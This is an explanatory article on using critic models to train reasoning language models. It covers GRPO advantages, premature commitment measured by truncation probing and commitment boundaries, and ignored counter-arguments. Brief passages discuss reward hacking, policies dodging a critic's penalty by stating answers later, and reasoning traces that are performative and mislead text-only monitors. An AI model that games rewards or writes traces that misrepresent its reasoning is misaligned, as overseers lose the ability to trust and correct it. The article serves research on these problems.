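# Training language models with critics of their own reasoning: detecting premature commitment and ignored counter-arguments

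## How reasoning models are trained and where a critic fits

Reasoning models are language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers mostly train them by rewarding only the answer, which does little to correct two faults in the reasoning. A model can settle on an answer before it has done the reasoning that should support it (premature commitment), or it can ignore an objection that any competent reader would raise (an ignored counter-argument). A critic is a model that reads a piece of reasoning and states what is wrong with it, often with a score. Researchers have begun to use this feedback as a training signal.

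Suppose a model gets this question: a town painted cycle lanes on its main roads, and in the following year injuries to cyclists rose by 30%. Did the lanes make cycling more dangerous? An invented piece of working might run:

> The question is whether the new lanes made cycling more dangerous. They did, because injuries went up by 30%. Painted lanes offer no physical protection, and they encourage drivers to pass cyclists more closely. The lanes also tend to end just before junctions, where many collisions happen. All of this fits the increase. Answer: yes.

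A good critic might write: "The second sentence already gives the answer, and the rest lists possible causes of a danger that nobody has established. The working leaves out how many people were cycling. New lanes attract cyclists, and if trips doubled while injuries rose by 30%, the risk per trip fell by 35%." The answer may be right, and the critic does not claim otherwise. It objects that the working gives no reason to believe the answer, and it names the missing fact, which a remark like "the reasoning could be more thorough" would not do.

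### Chain of thought and outcome rewards

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, also called a trace, before its final answer. The trace can therefore affect the answer, but it may not. For example, a model can write a page of algebra and then give the same number it would have given without the algebra.

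Reinforcement learning trains a model, called the policy, on its own attempts. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the procedure to a loop of three stages: the policy generates responses to a batch of questions, an assessor scores them, and an update to the policy makes the better responses more likely. The score can be an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right, or a process reward, which depends on the quality of the steps.

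Outcome rewards take relatively little work to provide when the correct answer is known or a program can check it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) summarises the case for them as "check the destination, skip the path". If a program can recognise a correct solution, nobody has to demonstrate how to reach it.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero. The model earned equally weighted rewards for a correct answer and for putting its working and answer inside the right markers, but none for the content of the working. Training lasted 10,400 steps, and at each step the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning traces also grew longer and came to include checks and fresh attempts, though no reward specifically targeted these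 changes. DeepSeek deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover. The result is a serious argument for leaving the chain of thought alone, and anyone who adds a critic has to get better results than R1-Zero did.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

The algorithm behind that run was group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of *G* responses to the same question, each response *i* receives a reward *r*, and the algorithm converts the rewards into advantages:

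$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, μ, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ. If a group has two right responses with reward 1 and two wrong ones with reward 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right responses get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the right responses and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. To keep the model from changing too much, training caps how much a single update can gain from changing a response's probability and penalizes drift from a frozen reference copy of the model.

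If only one of the four is right, the mean falls to 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.43, and the lone success gets +1.73 while each failure gets −0.58. For rewards of 0 and 1 with *k* right answers in the group, the formula simplifies to

$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

*Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) states as a theorem that every correct response gets the same positive score and every incorrect one the same negative score. That score applies to every step in the response, so good and bad steps in the same trace receive equal credit.

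When a hard question gets only one right answer in 16 responses, the simplified formula gives that response an advantage of 3.87, the largest possible in a group of that size. The algorithm then reinforces it more strongly than anything else in the batch, even if it was a lucky guess accompanied by some algebra.

### The other thing called a critic

"Critic" already has another meaning in reinforcement learning. In actor-critic methods, of which proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the usual example for language models, the policy is the actor and the critic is a value function. Given a question and the first part of a response, the value function predicts how much reward the policy can expect from there on. It outputs a number at every token and writes no text. PPO uses these predictions as the baseline for its advantages, and it has to keep retraining the value function because the expected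 reward changes with the policy.

GRPO replaces the value function with the group average, which saves the memory and computation of a second large trainable model. Besta and colleagues therefore call GRPO "critic-free". A critic-free algorithm in their sense can still take its rewards from a critic that writes objections, as several of the systems described below do.

A value function predicts reward, whatever the reward measures. If the reward is for correct answers and a policy reliably reaches them by recall, an accurate value function will assign high values throughout a derivation even when the derivation is worthless.

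### Right answers from bad reasoning

If the answer key for the cycle-lane question is "yes", the trace above scores 1. A trace in which the model looked for trip numbers, worked out the risk per trip and then answered "yes" would also score 1, and both would get the same advantage. Outcome rewards discourage bad reasoning only to the extent that it produces wrong answers, so they discourage it only weakly on a yes-or-no question, where bad reasoning can easily lead to the right answer.

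In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied maths solutions that reached the right answer by unsound reasoning. They had four annotators review such solutions from Qwen3-4B, a small model, after it had been trained on outcome rewards, and sorted 131 faults into six kinds. The most common, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by *x* when *x* could be zero. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, such as reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. In 21 cases the model generalised from a few examples to a rule that happened to hold.

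The "miracle steps" of the title, also 21 cases, come closest to premature commitment. One problem asked for all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. The model tried two pairs, failed with both, and then wrote down the correct pair with no derivation. It checked the pair for *n* = 1 and declared the problem solved. Mang and colleagues made the model answer with no working and looked at its 64 most likely answers to find out where such answers come from. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the miracle-step problems, against 63% for problems with other kinds of fault. They suspect that the model memorised the answers during pretraining. The comparison rests on few cases, but at either rate the model often had access to the answer before it reasoned.

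Larger models also reached right answers through faulty reasoning. On 32 questions that the small model had only ever got right that way, the fault appeared in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Mang and colleagues chose the questions to catch this fault and the models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence of how often it happens on ordinary questions or in current systems.

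Right answers and good reasoning seem to coincide even less often outside mathematics. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had one model audit other models' reasoning traces on MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning. The auditor flagged at least one flaw in 67.2% of the traces with right answers and found no flaws in 18.7% of the traces with wrong answers. Some of the flagged flaws are trivial imprecisions, and a stricter or laxer auditor would change both numbers.

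*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence that training suffers when a final-answer check ignores the reasoning. The evidence comes from training models to pick out good solutions. The paper compared labels from a final-answer check with whole-solution labels from a large model that had learned to judge steps, using identical sets of solutions. The large model's labels produced better selectors. The paper's explanation is that the large model recognised right answers with wrong reasoning, which the answer check marked as correct.

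### Why labels for each step are scarce

Grading every step would close the gap. Lightman and colleagues paid annotators to label each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. Their data set, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. That is more than ten labels per solution, and they cover only competition mathematics, where a program could already check the final answers.

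Besides being expensive, labels go out of date, because they describe one model's solutions and a policy under training soon writes different ones. *DeepSeekMath* notes that an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy, so DeepSeek also experimented with retraining it on fresh samples as the policy changed.

Judges also disagree about what makes a good step. *PRO-Step* (2026), a study of models that search for documents while they reason, includes an audit of labels produced by the open model QwQ-32B. The audit measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 on steps that gave an answer, 0.52 on search steps, and only 0.12 on the reasoning steps in between. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, and they were judged on whether they added "new useful information", which is a vaguer question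 than whether an equation is correct. But a critic of arguments has to make similar judgements.

The usual way to avoid human labelling is to have machines produce the labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) mentions automatically constructed labels and step checkers trained with formal verification tools. Many automatic methods need an answer key to work out which steps were good, so they can't be used where no key exists. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) needs no answer key. A model writes 16 independent verifications of each solution, and a majority vote determines the label for each step. The vote matched the researchers' own labels on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single verification. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* raises the standing objection to all these methods, which is that a learned judge of steps brings back the opacity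 and openness to gaming that checkable answers had removed.

### History

Training with critiques and grading individual reasoning steps have separate origins. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic had a model respond to harmful prompts, criticise each response against a written principle and revise it, then trained on the revisions. A second stage used a model's comparisons between pairs of responses, instead of human comparisons, to train a preference model for reinforcement learning. The critiques addressed harm rather than bad arguments. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new, longer constitution that replaced rules with explained principles. Fortune (2026) reports that the model still uses the constitution to critique and revise its own responses in training, and Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that it is also used for synthetic data and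 for ranking responses. Uesato and colleagues tested process supervision, which grades each reasoning step, in 2022 and found that it performed about as well as outcome supervision on grade-school mathematics. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clear difference on harder problems. Their step-trained reward model, choosing among many solutions to each problem, solved 78.2% of a 500-problem test set and beat both an outcome-trained model and a majority vote. They used the model only to choose solutions and left reinforcement learning with it to future work. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) applied reinforcement learning with a reward at the end of each reasoning step. A year later *DeepSeek-R1* returned to checking answers for its reasoning tasks, while ScalePRM and similar projects kept process rewards but replaced the human labels.

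### The loop, and three ways into it

A complete loop with a critic has four steps. The policy drafts a trace and an answer. The critic writes objections to them, usually with a score. The policy revises the draft to address the objections. Finally, the reward comes from the answer key if there is one, the critic's score if there is not, or a mixture of the two. When revising its draft in the cycle-lane case, the policy would look for the number of trips people made before and after, find no figure in the question, and conclude that the injury count alone is not enough to answer it. Mang and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues both skip the revision and reward the draft directly.

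A critique can enter training at three places.

**A critic can select or rewrite the training data.** *DeepSeek-R1* includes a stage of rejection sampling, in which the developers sample many responses, keep the acceptable ones and fine-tune the model on them. The basic filter is whether the answer is correct. A critic can tighten it by removing correct answers with bad reasoning, or it can supply objections for a rewrite, as in the first stage of Constitutional AI. Developers can read the data before they train on it, and the model cannot adapt to the critic during a run. However, the training signal is weaker because the model only imitates the traces that were kept and is not penalized for producing traces like the rejected ones.

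**A critic can provide the reward.** Mang and colleagues train a model to score the whole trace against a rubric written for that problem. Under this reward, miracle steps became 71% rarer than under outcome-only training. The share of 2024 AIME problems that the policy solved soundly at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, though the test has only 30 problems. Rahman and colleagues use their critic's final yes-or-no verdict as the reward. With a critic that explains each judgement in writing, they report 47.4% average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, against 43.9% for a reward based on true answers. A version that only marked steps as correct or incorrect reached just 44.1%, even though it had been slightly better at finding errors on a standard test (F1 of 67.5 against 65.7). A critic's skill at finding errors may therefore be a poor guide to how useful it is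 as a reward.

DeepSeek did not use learned outcome or process reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks. It said that retraining them takes extra resources and that they can lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when reward can rise while correctness falls.

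**The critic can adjust the advantage** after GRPO has computed it from the answers. In the four-response example, suppose response B is right but commits to its answer in the second sentence. A critic that changes the reward could halve B's, making the rewards 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. A critic that adjusts the advantage would instead leave the rewards alone and subtract 0.5 from B's advantage.

| Response | Advantage, answers only | Critic changes the reward | Critic changes the advantage |
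|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, sound reasoning | +1.00 | +1.51 | +1.00 |
| B: right, answer fixed early | +1.00 | +0.30 | +0.50 |
| C: wrong | −1.00 | −0.90 | −1.00 |
| D: wrong | −1.00 | −0.90 | −1.00 |

Changing one response's reward before normalisation shifts the advantage of every response in the group. This causes problems on easy questions. If all four responses are right and the critic takes half a point off one of them, that response gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58. If the critic takes off only a hundredth of a point, the advantages are the same, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards however small it is. A trivial complaint therefore counts as much as a serious one. A penalty subtracted from the advantage after normalisation keeps the size the designer gave it.

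The adjustment can also work on single steps. In what Rahman and colleagues call selective advantage, a token keeps a positive advantage only if the critic judges its step correct, and a negative advantage only if the critic judges its step incorrect. All other tokens get an advantage of zero. An incorrect step in a response with a good result is therefore neither rewarded nor penalized.

Gai and colleagues also subtract a penalty from the advantage, but they compute it without a critic. They use the confidence trajectory, which tracks how often the model gives a particular answer when they cut off its reasoning at successive points. They judged that running a strong external monitor at every training step would cost too much.

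## Measuring when a chain of thought has settled on its answer

In the cycle-lane example, the model clearly committed early, because the answer is in the second sentence. Usually the answer appears only in the last line, so it is harder to tell from the text when the model settled on it. Researchers find out by interrupting the model and asking for its answer.

### Truncation probing

The procedure works on a finished trace:

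1. Let the model complete its reasoning, and record its final answer.
2. Cut the trace at a fixed point, say after the first 10% of its tokens.
3. Close the reasoning there and prompt the model to answer at once.
4. Repeat the prompt several times, and record the share of forced answers that match the final answer.
5. Do the same at the other cuts.

The shares, in order, form the confidence trajectory. Gai and colleagues make eleven cuts, at 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%. At the 0% cut, the model sees only the question. If nine of its ten forced answers to the cycle-lane question are already "yes", the answer was almost settled before the working began. Because the shares are based on agreement with the model's own final answer, the trajectory shows when the model settled on that answer but not whether it is right.

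Probing is simple, but forcing ten answers at each of eleven cuts takes 110 short generations for a single trace. It also requires access to the model that produced the trace, so it can't be used when only the text is available.

### Turning a trajectory into a number

To sort traces into groups, Gai and colleagues reduce each trajectory to Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which measures how closely two lists agree in order. One list is the position of the cut, *i*, from 1 to 11. The other is the rank of the agreement at that cut, *R*, where tied values share the average of their ranks. Both lists average 6, so

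$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (i-6)(R_i-6)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (i-6)^2 \, \sum_i (R_i-6)^2}}$$

A trajectory that rises at every cut has a ρ of 1, and one with no trend has a ρ near 0. By default, a trace with a ρ below 0.4 counts as prematurely confident, and one with a ρ of 0.4 or above counts as progressively confident.

A flat trajectory might have five agreement values of 0.9 and six of 1.0, mixed from start to finish. The lower values share rank 3 and the higher ones share rank 8.5. If they alternate as in the first row of the table below, the numerator is 11 and the two sums under the root are 110 and 82.5, so ρ is 0.12. For the climbing trajectory in the second row, the numerator is 107 and the sums are 110 and 108.5, so ρ is 0.98.

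| Invented trajectory | Agreement at 0%, 10%, … 100% | ρ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat and high | 0.9, 1, 0.9, 1, 1, 0.9, 1, 0.9, 1, 0.9, 1 | 0.12 | premature |
| Steady climb | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.98 | progressive |
| High, with a small rise | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.87 | progressive |
| Unsettled until the end | 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 1 | −0.03 | premature |

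The measure mislabels the last two rows. In the third, the model gave its final answer 90% of the time before any reasoning, but ρ depends only on order, so a rise of ten points counts as much as a rise of ninety. In the fourth, the model had no settled answer until the last cut, but random variation among the low values obscures the jump. A trajectory that stays at exactly 100%, the clearest case of early confidence, has no ρ because its ranks do not vary, so it needs a separate rule.

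Gai and colleagues also tried a second measure, which compares early agreement with late agreement and so accounts for the size of the rise. With a cutoff tuned for each benchmark, it classified more than 87% of traces the same way as ρ, so cases like the last two rows are probably a minority in their data.

### Does early confidence go with bad reasoning?

Gai and colleagues tested this on two models with 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The second is a reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They used four benchmarks: CSQA (common sense), GPQA (graduate-level science), LSAT (logic questions from the American law school admission test) and MuSR (murder mysteries and similar multi-step puzzles).

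OpenAI's o3-mini then audited every trace in two phases. In the first phase, it broke the text into single claims and, without judging them, labelled each as a fact taken from the question, an inference, a rule, or organisation such as "let me consider option A". In the second phase, it checked each fact against the question, and each inference against both the claims meant to support it and everything stated earlier in the trace. In the cycle-lane trace, "They did, because injuries went up by 30%" would split into a fact, which passes, and an inference that does not follow from it.

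The auditor sorted flaws into five categories. A misreading misstates the question. Ignored evidence means the trace overlooks strong evidence in the question for a different answer. A wrong conclusion is a final answer that contradicts the reasoning before it. An unsupported conclusion is given without justification, and an internal contradiction is a statement that conflicts with an earlier one in the same trace. The auditor also had to cite specific text from the question for every flaw, which discourages it from inventing flaws but narrows what it can find. It would probably miss the missing number of cyclists, because the cycle-lane question never mentions that number.

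| Benchmark | Flaws per trace, premature | Flaws per trace, progressive | Ratio | Critical flaws, premature / progressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 0.47 | 0.17 | 2.8 | 0.43 / 0.14 |
| GPQA | 2.78 | 2.50 | 1.1 | 2.14 / 1.90 |
| LSAT | 5.84 | 4.36 | 1.3 | 4.75 / 3.71 |
| MuSR | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 0.79 / 0.73 |

Critical flaws are those likely to change the final answer. The paper calls the gap "large and consistent", which fits CSQA much better than the other datasets. On CSQA, the auditor found at least one flaw in 40.0% of the prematurely confident traces and 16.2% of the others. On MuSR, the figures were 66.1% and 63.3%, and the order of the two groups reversed at some other thresholds for ρ. On LSAT, the auditor flagged about 94% of traces in both groups, so only the flaw counts are informative there.

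The CSQA gap also depends on the threshold separating the premature group from the progressive group. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the premature group's average from 0.47 flaws to 0.24, while the progressive group's average stays between 0.17 and 0.19. The published rates at different thresholds are consistent only if between 11% and 17% of the CSQA traces fell below 0.4, so the large gap at that threshold comes from a fairly small group with very flat trajectories.

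Wrong answers usually involve flawed reasoning, so early confidence might predict flaws only because it predicts wrong answers. Gai and colleagues checked this by keeping only the traces with correct answers. Prematurely confident traces were still flawed more often than the others, though the size of the gap varied a lot with the dataset and threshold. On CSQA, 10.0% of the prematurely confident traces had a flaw at the 0.4 threshold, against 4.8% of the others. At 0.5, the threshold quoted in the main text, the rates were 12.5% and 3.7%. On GPQA, they were 71.4% and 56.8% at 0.4, and 64.5% and 61.0% at 0.5.

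Replacing the auditor with DeepSeek-R1 left a smaller gap on CSQA, 30.0% against 20.4%. On the other three benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 flagged about 90% to 100% of traces, too many for the share of flawed traces to be a useful measure. The study is observational, and none of these checks rules out the possibility that the prematurely confident group simply contains different questions.

Wrong conclusions were the most common flaw on all four benchmarks, and on CSQA they were 2.6 times as frequent in the prematurely confident group. Ignored evidence, the category closest to an ignored counter-argument, was 4.5 times as frequent in that group on LSAT. In several of the other comparisons, the flaw was less frequent in the prematurely confident group.

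The example Gai and colleagues give for the link shows a very flat trajectory but, as quoted, no clear contradiction. A CSQA question describes James, who thinks of criminal justice as a computer program, and asks which ideas he might not like. The model wrote that James would likely favour option D, "control model", and then answered A, "manual". At every cut, at least 92% of forced answers were already A. They count this as a wrong conclusion because the answer conflicts with what the model wrote about D. But the question asks what James would *dislike*, so it is consistent to reject D because he would favour it and choose another option.

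Another CSQA trace in the same paper illustrates the flaw much better. The question was what committing murder could prevent someone from doing. The model reasoned that murder does not prevent a person from going to jail and probably causes it, and then answered "go to jail". Here the conclusion contradicts the argument, and any critic that read the text could catch the error.

### The commitment boundary

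Eleven cuts are coarse, since each tenth of a long trace can contain many sentences. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut after every sentence instead, and recorded the model's most likely answer and its probability at each cut. They set a threshold halfway between the probability with no reasoning and the probability with all of it. They treated the model as having no guess below the threshold and either a temporary or a final guess above it.

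They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B on two sets of competition math problems, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. They kept only traces in which the reasoning mattered, dropping those where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning and those where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5.

Even on these questions, confidence rarely built up bit by bit. Suppose the probability after successive sentences runs 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.91, 0.93. The jump of 0.66 at the fourth value dwarfs the others, and the sentence that produced it is the commitment boundary:

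$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

In 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the second largest. The boundary, where the answer stabilised, came 43–68% of the way through the reasoning for gpt-oss-20b but only 13–23% for gemma-4-26B. Its position depended more on the model than on the task.

To check whether this later text affects the answer, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025, the harder of the two mathematics sets. The model kept its answer in 95% of runs when 20% of the numbers after the boundary were changed, and in 61% when 20% of the numbers before it were changed. When 50% were changed, the figures were 72% and 27%. These gaps are large, though the comparison is slightly uneven, because in the runs with early changes the model saw only the text up to the boundary and had no later working in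 which it might have caught the error.

A model that works out a problem in the first fifth of its trace and spends the rest checking has an early boundary, but it has not committed prematurely, because its answer came from its reasoning. In many of the gpt-oss-20b traces, the model made one or more temporary guesses before the boundary and then revised them. Those traces were more than twice as long as the ones that went straight to the final answer. Gai and colleagues' measure roughly distinguishes an early boundary from premature commitment. A trajectory that stays at 10% for the first two cuts and is at 100% from then on gets a ρ of 0.67, so it counts as progressive even though it settles at the 20% mark.

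Forcing an answer after every sentence is too slow for routine use, so Scalena and colleagues trained an attention probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations over the last few sentences whether the model has no guess, a temporary guess or its final one. They trained it on half of the traces from MATH-500, the easier mathematics set. On held-out traces from the same set, it detected the boundary in 92% of cases for gpt-oss-20b, 98% for Qwen3-14B and 62% for gemma-4-26B. It seldom identified the exact sentence (27%, 4% and 15%) and more often fired late. On the three other data sets, detection ranged from 69% to 99%, and in the worst case the probe fired too early on 21% of traces.

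The probe was trained on labels from truncation probing, so that method's errors carry over to it. It also requires access to activations, so developers can use it on models they train, but an outside critic can't use it on a closed model.

### When the answer forms before the text shows it

Probes of this kind let researchers compare when a model settled on an answer with when it wrote the answer down. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for nine open models on seven benchmarks in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. They used the logit lens, which converts the internal state at a given layer into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last. They counted a model as committed at a reasoning step when the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and they searched the text for the point where that answer first appeared. The two signals agreed on 61.9%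 of steps.

Agreement varied widely around the average from one benchmark to another. Llama 3.1 8B reached 91.4% agreement on a set of explicit logic problems, while Qwen2.5-32B reached 4.4% on ProsQA, which asks for paths through a graph. On one ProsQA question, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had the answer by the first step but kept writing. That model got 98.3% of ProsQA questions right, so the mismatch didn't lower its accuracy much.

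Li and colleagues classified 168,302 mismatches and labelled 58.0% of them confabulated steps, in which the model keeps producing deliberative text after its answer has stabilised. The detector uses a looser criterion, requiring only that the two signals disagree and that the probability of the answer moves by less than 0.02. A step would also qualify if the probability stayed low after the answer had appeared in the text, which could happen as soon as a model lists the options. An estimated 85.4% of these steps came from traces in which the model had *not* locked on to the answer two or more steps before writing it. The 58.0% figure is therefore doubtful as a measure of how often the model kept writing after it had committed, though it is a good measure of how often the probability barely changed.

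There is better evidence that these steps contribute little. When Li and colleagues replaced the text of these steps, accuracy changed by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing neighbouring or random steps hurt accuracy more. Cutting a trace at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step.

A critic that reads only the text can't tell whether a model needed its derivation to reach the answer, because a model that has merely learned to write derivations before answers can produce the same words. The usual signs of deliberation don't settle the question either. Scalena and colleagues found that sentences after the boundary often begin with hedging and that the model frequently rechecks or challenges its own answer there, while the answer it would give stays the same. A critic that takes "wait, let me verify" as a sign that the model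 is still undecided will therefore often be wrong. If a critic penalises only visible early answers, the policy can easily avoid the penalty by stating its answer later.

The direct evidence that such critics miss early commitment is weaker than this argument suggests. Li and colleagues had three language models label 300 traces, and the majority vote matched the activation-based label only 24% of the time. They present this as proof that fluent text fools readers. But the judges gave one label to a whole trace, whereas the detectors counted single steps, and according to the appendix the judges also received summary signals from the detection pipeline. The judges also chose the label "premature convergence" 82% of the time, so the low agreement does not show that they missed early commitment. Boppana and colleagues (2026), as described by Scalena and colleagues, made a cleaner comparison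 by applying a text-only monitor and an activation probe to the same step. They found that the probe could decode the final answer from the activations before the text mentioned it.

The two methods also have different limitations. Only a critic can identify the step that doesn't follow, as with the murder question. On GPQA and MuSR, a flat trajectory barely raised the expected number of flaws.

### When early commitment does harm

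A flat trajectory can be harmless. If a model is asked for seven times eight, its trajectory will be flat at 100% because it can answer without writing out any reasoning. Even on CSQA, where premature confidence was most strongly linked to flaws, the auditor found no flaw in 60% of the prematurely confident traces. A training signal that penalized every flat trajectory would therefore penalize many competent answers.

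Separating the harmful cases requires knowing what further reasoning would do to the answer. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, define two probabilities at each point *t* of a trace. One, π, is the chance that the answer the model would give if stopped now is correct. The other, Φ, is the chance that its eventual answer will be correct if it continues. They call π the "commitment", although it measures correctness and not how settled the model is, and they call Φ the "verdict". The expected gain in accuracy from stopping at *t* is

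$$\pi_t - \Phi_t$$

Suppose two traces each have a 50% chance of ending with the correct answer if reasoning continues. The current answer has a 75% chance of being correct in the first trace and a 25% chance in the second, so stopping now would raise expected accuracy by 25 percentage points in the first and lower it by 25 in the second. A monitor that forecasts only the final outcome would treat the two traces alike. Tracking the forecast over time doesn't help, because an accurate forecast already accounts for the expected effect of further reasoning, so its next change is zero on average whether that reasoning helps or hurts.

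Zhou and colleagues then measured how often a model abandons a correct answer as it keeps reasoning. They probed a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model every 512 tokens on MATH-500 and found 379 positions at which it first held a correct answer. They let the model continue four times from each position. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2). The model kept the correct answer all four times at 348 of the 379 positions, and most of the losses came from a few problems. Even a perfect stopping rule with access to the answer key would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points for this model and 2.5 for one with 7 billion parameters.

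So in this setting, a model that keeps writing after it settles on a right answer mostly wastes tokens. The result covers only mathematics and models of up to 8 billion parameters. It could well differ for arguments, where a model can abandon a sound position without making a calculation error.

One of their experiments also shows a limitation of truncation probing. At 90 of these points, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence claiming that an earlier step was wrong and giving a different value as the correct answer. When they forced an answer immediately afterwards, it was correct only 32.2% of the time and matched the planted value 64.4% of the time. When they let the model continue, its final answer was correct 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the planted sentence. A single sentence can therefore change the forced answer without changing the answer the model would eventually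 reach. Scalena and colleagues raise a related concern about their own method, that the prompt demanding an answer may make the model commit to one it would otherwise have kept evaluating. Forced answers taken throughout the chain of thought are safer evidence than one taken at a single point.

The difference π − Φ cannot detect when a model fixes on a wrong answer at the start and never changes it. Both probabilities are then zero, so their difference is also zero, and neither stopping nor continuing would help. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a constantly wrong answer satisfies their condition for zero drift. Yet this is the most harmful kind of early commitment. The model loses the accuracy it would have had if it had reasoned openly, and probing a single trace cannot reveal that loss. Detecting it requires a comparison with a model that reasons differently, which the training experiments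 of Gai and colleagues provide.

*The Image Still Has a Say* (Pan, Xu and Shen, 2026), a study of questions about images, gives a rough idea of how often models get stuck on wrong answers. Pan and colleagues took the questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got wrong and scored every option after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the reasoning. In 33.8% of the errors, the wrong option had taken the lead by the midpoint and never lost it. On average, the correct option was slightly ahead before any reasoning (0.285 against 0.268), but the wrong one was ahead after the first quarter (0.285 against 0.266). In these cases, the early reasoning moved the model toward the wrong answer. The 33.8% figure covers only errors, so it doesn't show whether right answers settle just as early, in which case early settling would not be a sign of trouble.

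A correct early answer can still harm training if the question needed a derivation, as with the "miracle steps" that Mang and colleagues found.

### A different fault with the same name

Some papers use "premature commitment" in a different sense. In *TopoBench*, a study of how language models solve grid puzzles, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) apply the label when a model adopts a provably wrong configuration and pursues it for three or more steps, whether or not it has settled on a final answer.

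They had GPT-5-mini label the reasoning of DeepSeek V3.2 and found this fault in 32% of 455 failed attempts. To test whether it causes failure, they gave the model roughly the first 15% of a solution and let it continue. When they replaced the correct opening with one that went wrong at the first move but had not yet visibly broken a rule, accuracy fell by 20.8 points on Bridges, a puzzle about connecting islands, and by 11.3 points on Undead, a puzzle about placing monsters among mirrors. Going round in circles was about as common in the failed attempts (33%), but injecting it had no measurable effect. So how often a critic sees a fault is a poor guide to how much that fault should count in a reward.

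This experiment tests whether the model can recover from a bad start that someone else chose, and it covers only one model and two puzzles. But the fault is real, and it is the easier of the two for a critic to handle because the wrong configuration appears in the text and a program that knows the rules can prove it wrong. Telling the model to avoid the fault is less promising. Maniparambil and colleagues tried eleven prompt conditions on Bridges, including instructions to plan and demonstrations of backtracking, and none significantly improved accuracy on the hard puzzles.

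## Detecting a counter-argument that the reasoning ignored

Unlike a wrong puzzle configuration, an ignored counter-argument often leaves nothing in the text to check. The cycle-lane trace never mentions how many people were cycling, so a critic has to come up with that point itself before it can object to the omission.

### Four judgements

A critic that reports an ignored counter-argument judges that an objection exists, that it bears on the conclusion, that a competent reader would readily raise it, and that the trace does not answer it. This breakdown only spells out the definition and comes from no published source, but it is useful because each judgement needs different information and goes wrong in a different way.

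Finding an objection requires knowledge from outside the trace, and often from outside the question. A critic that can cite only the question, like the auditor Gai and colleagues used to find ignored evidence, will miss some objections. A critic can also invent an objection, such as claiming without evidence that the town changed how it counts injuries. Models that aren't asked to look for faults mostly err by missing them. For *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) planted a faulty premise in each of 4,623 requests for recommendations, such as a request for a book in large print when the catalogue does not list print size. Eleven models pointed out the fault 51.5% of the time on average. In a separate comparison of 400 matched pairs of faulty and sound requests, the models objected to 49.45% of the faulty requests and only 0.55% of the sound ones. A model asked to act as a critic would presumably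 find more faults but also raise more false alarms.

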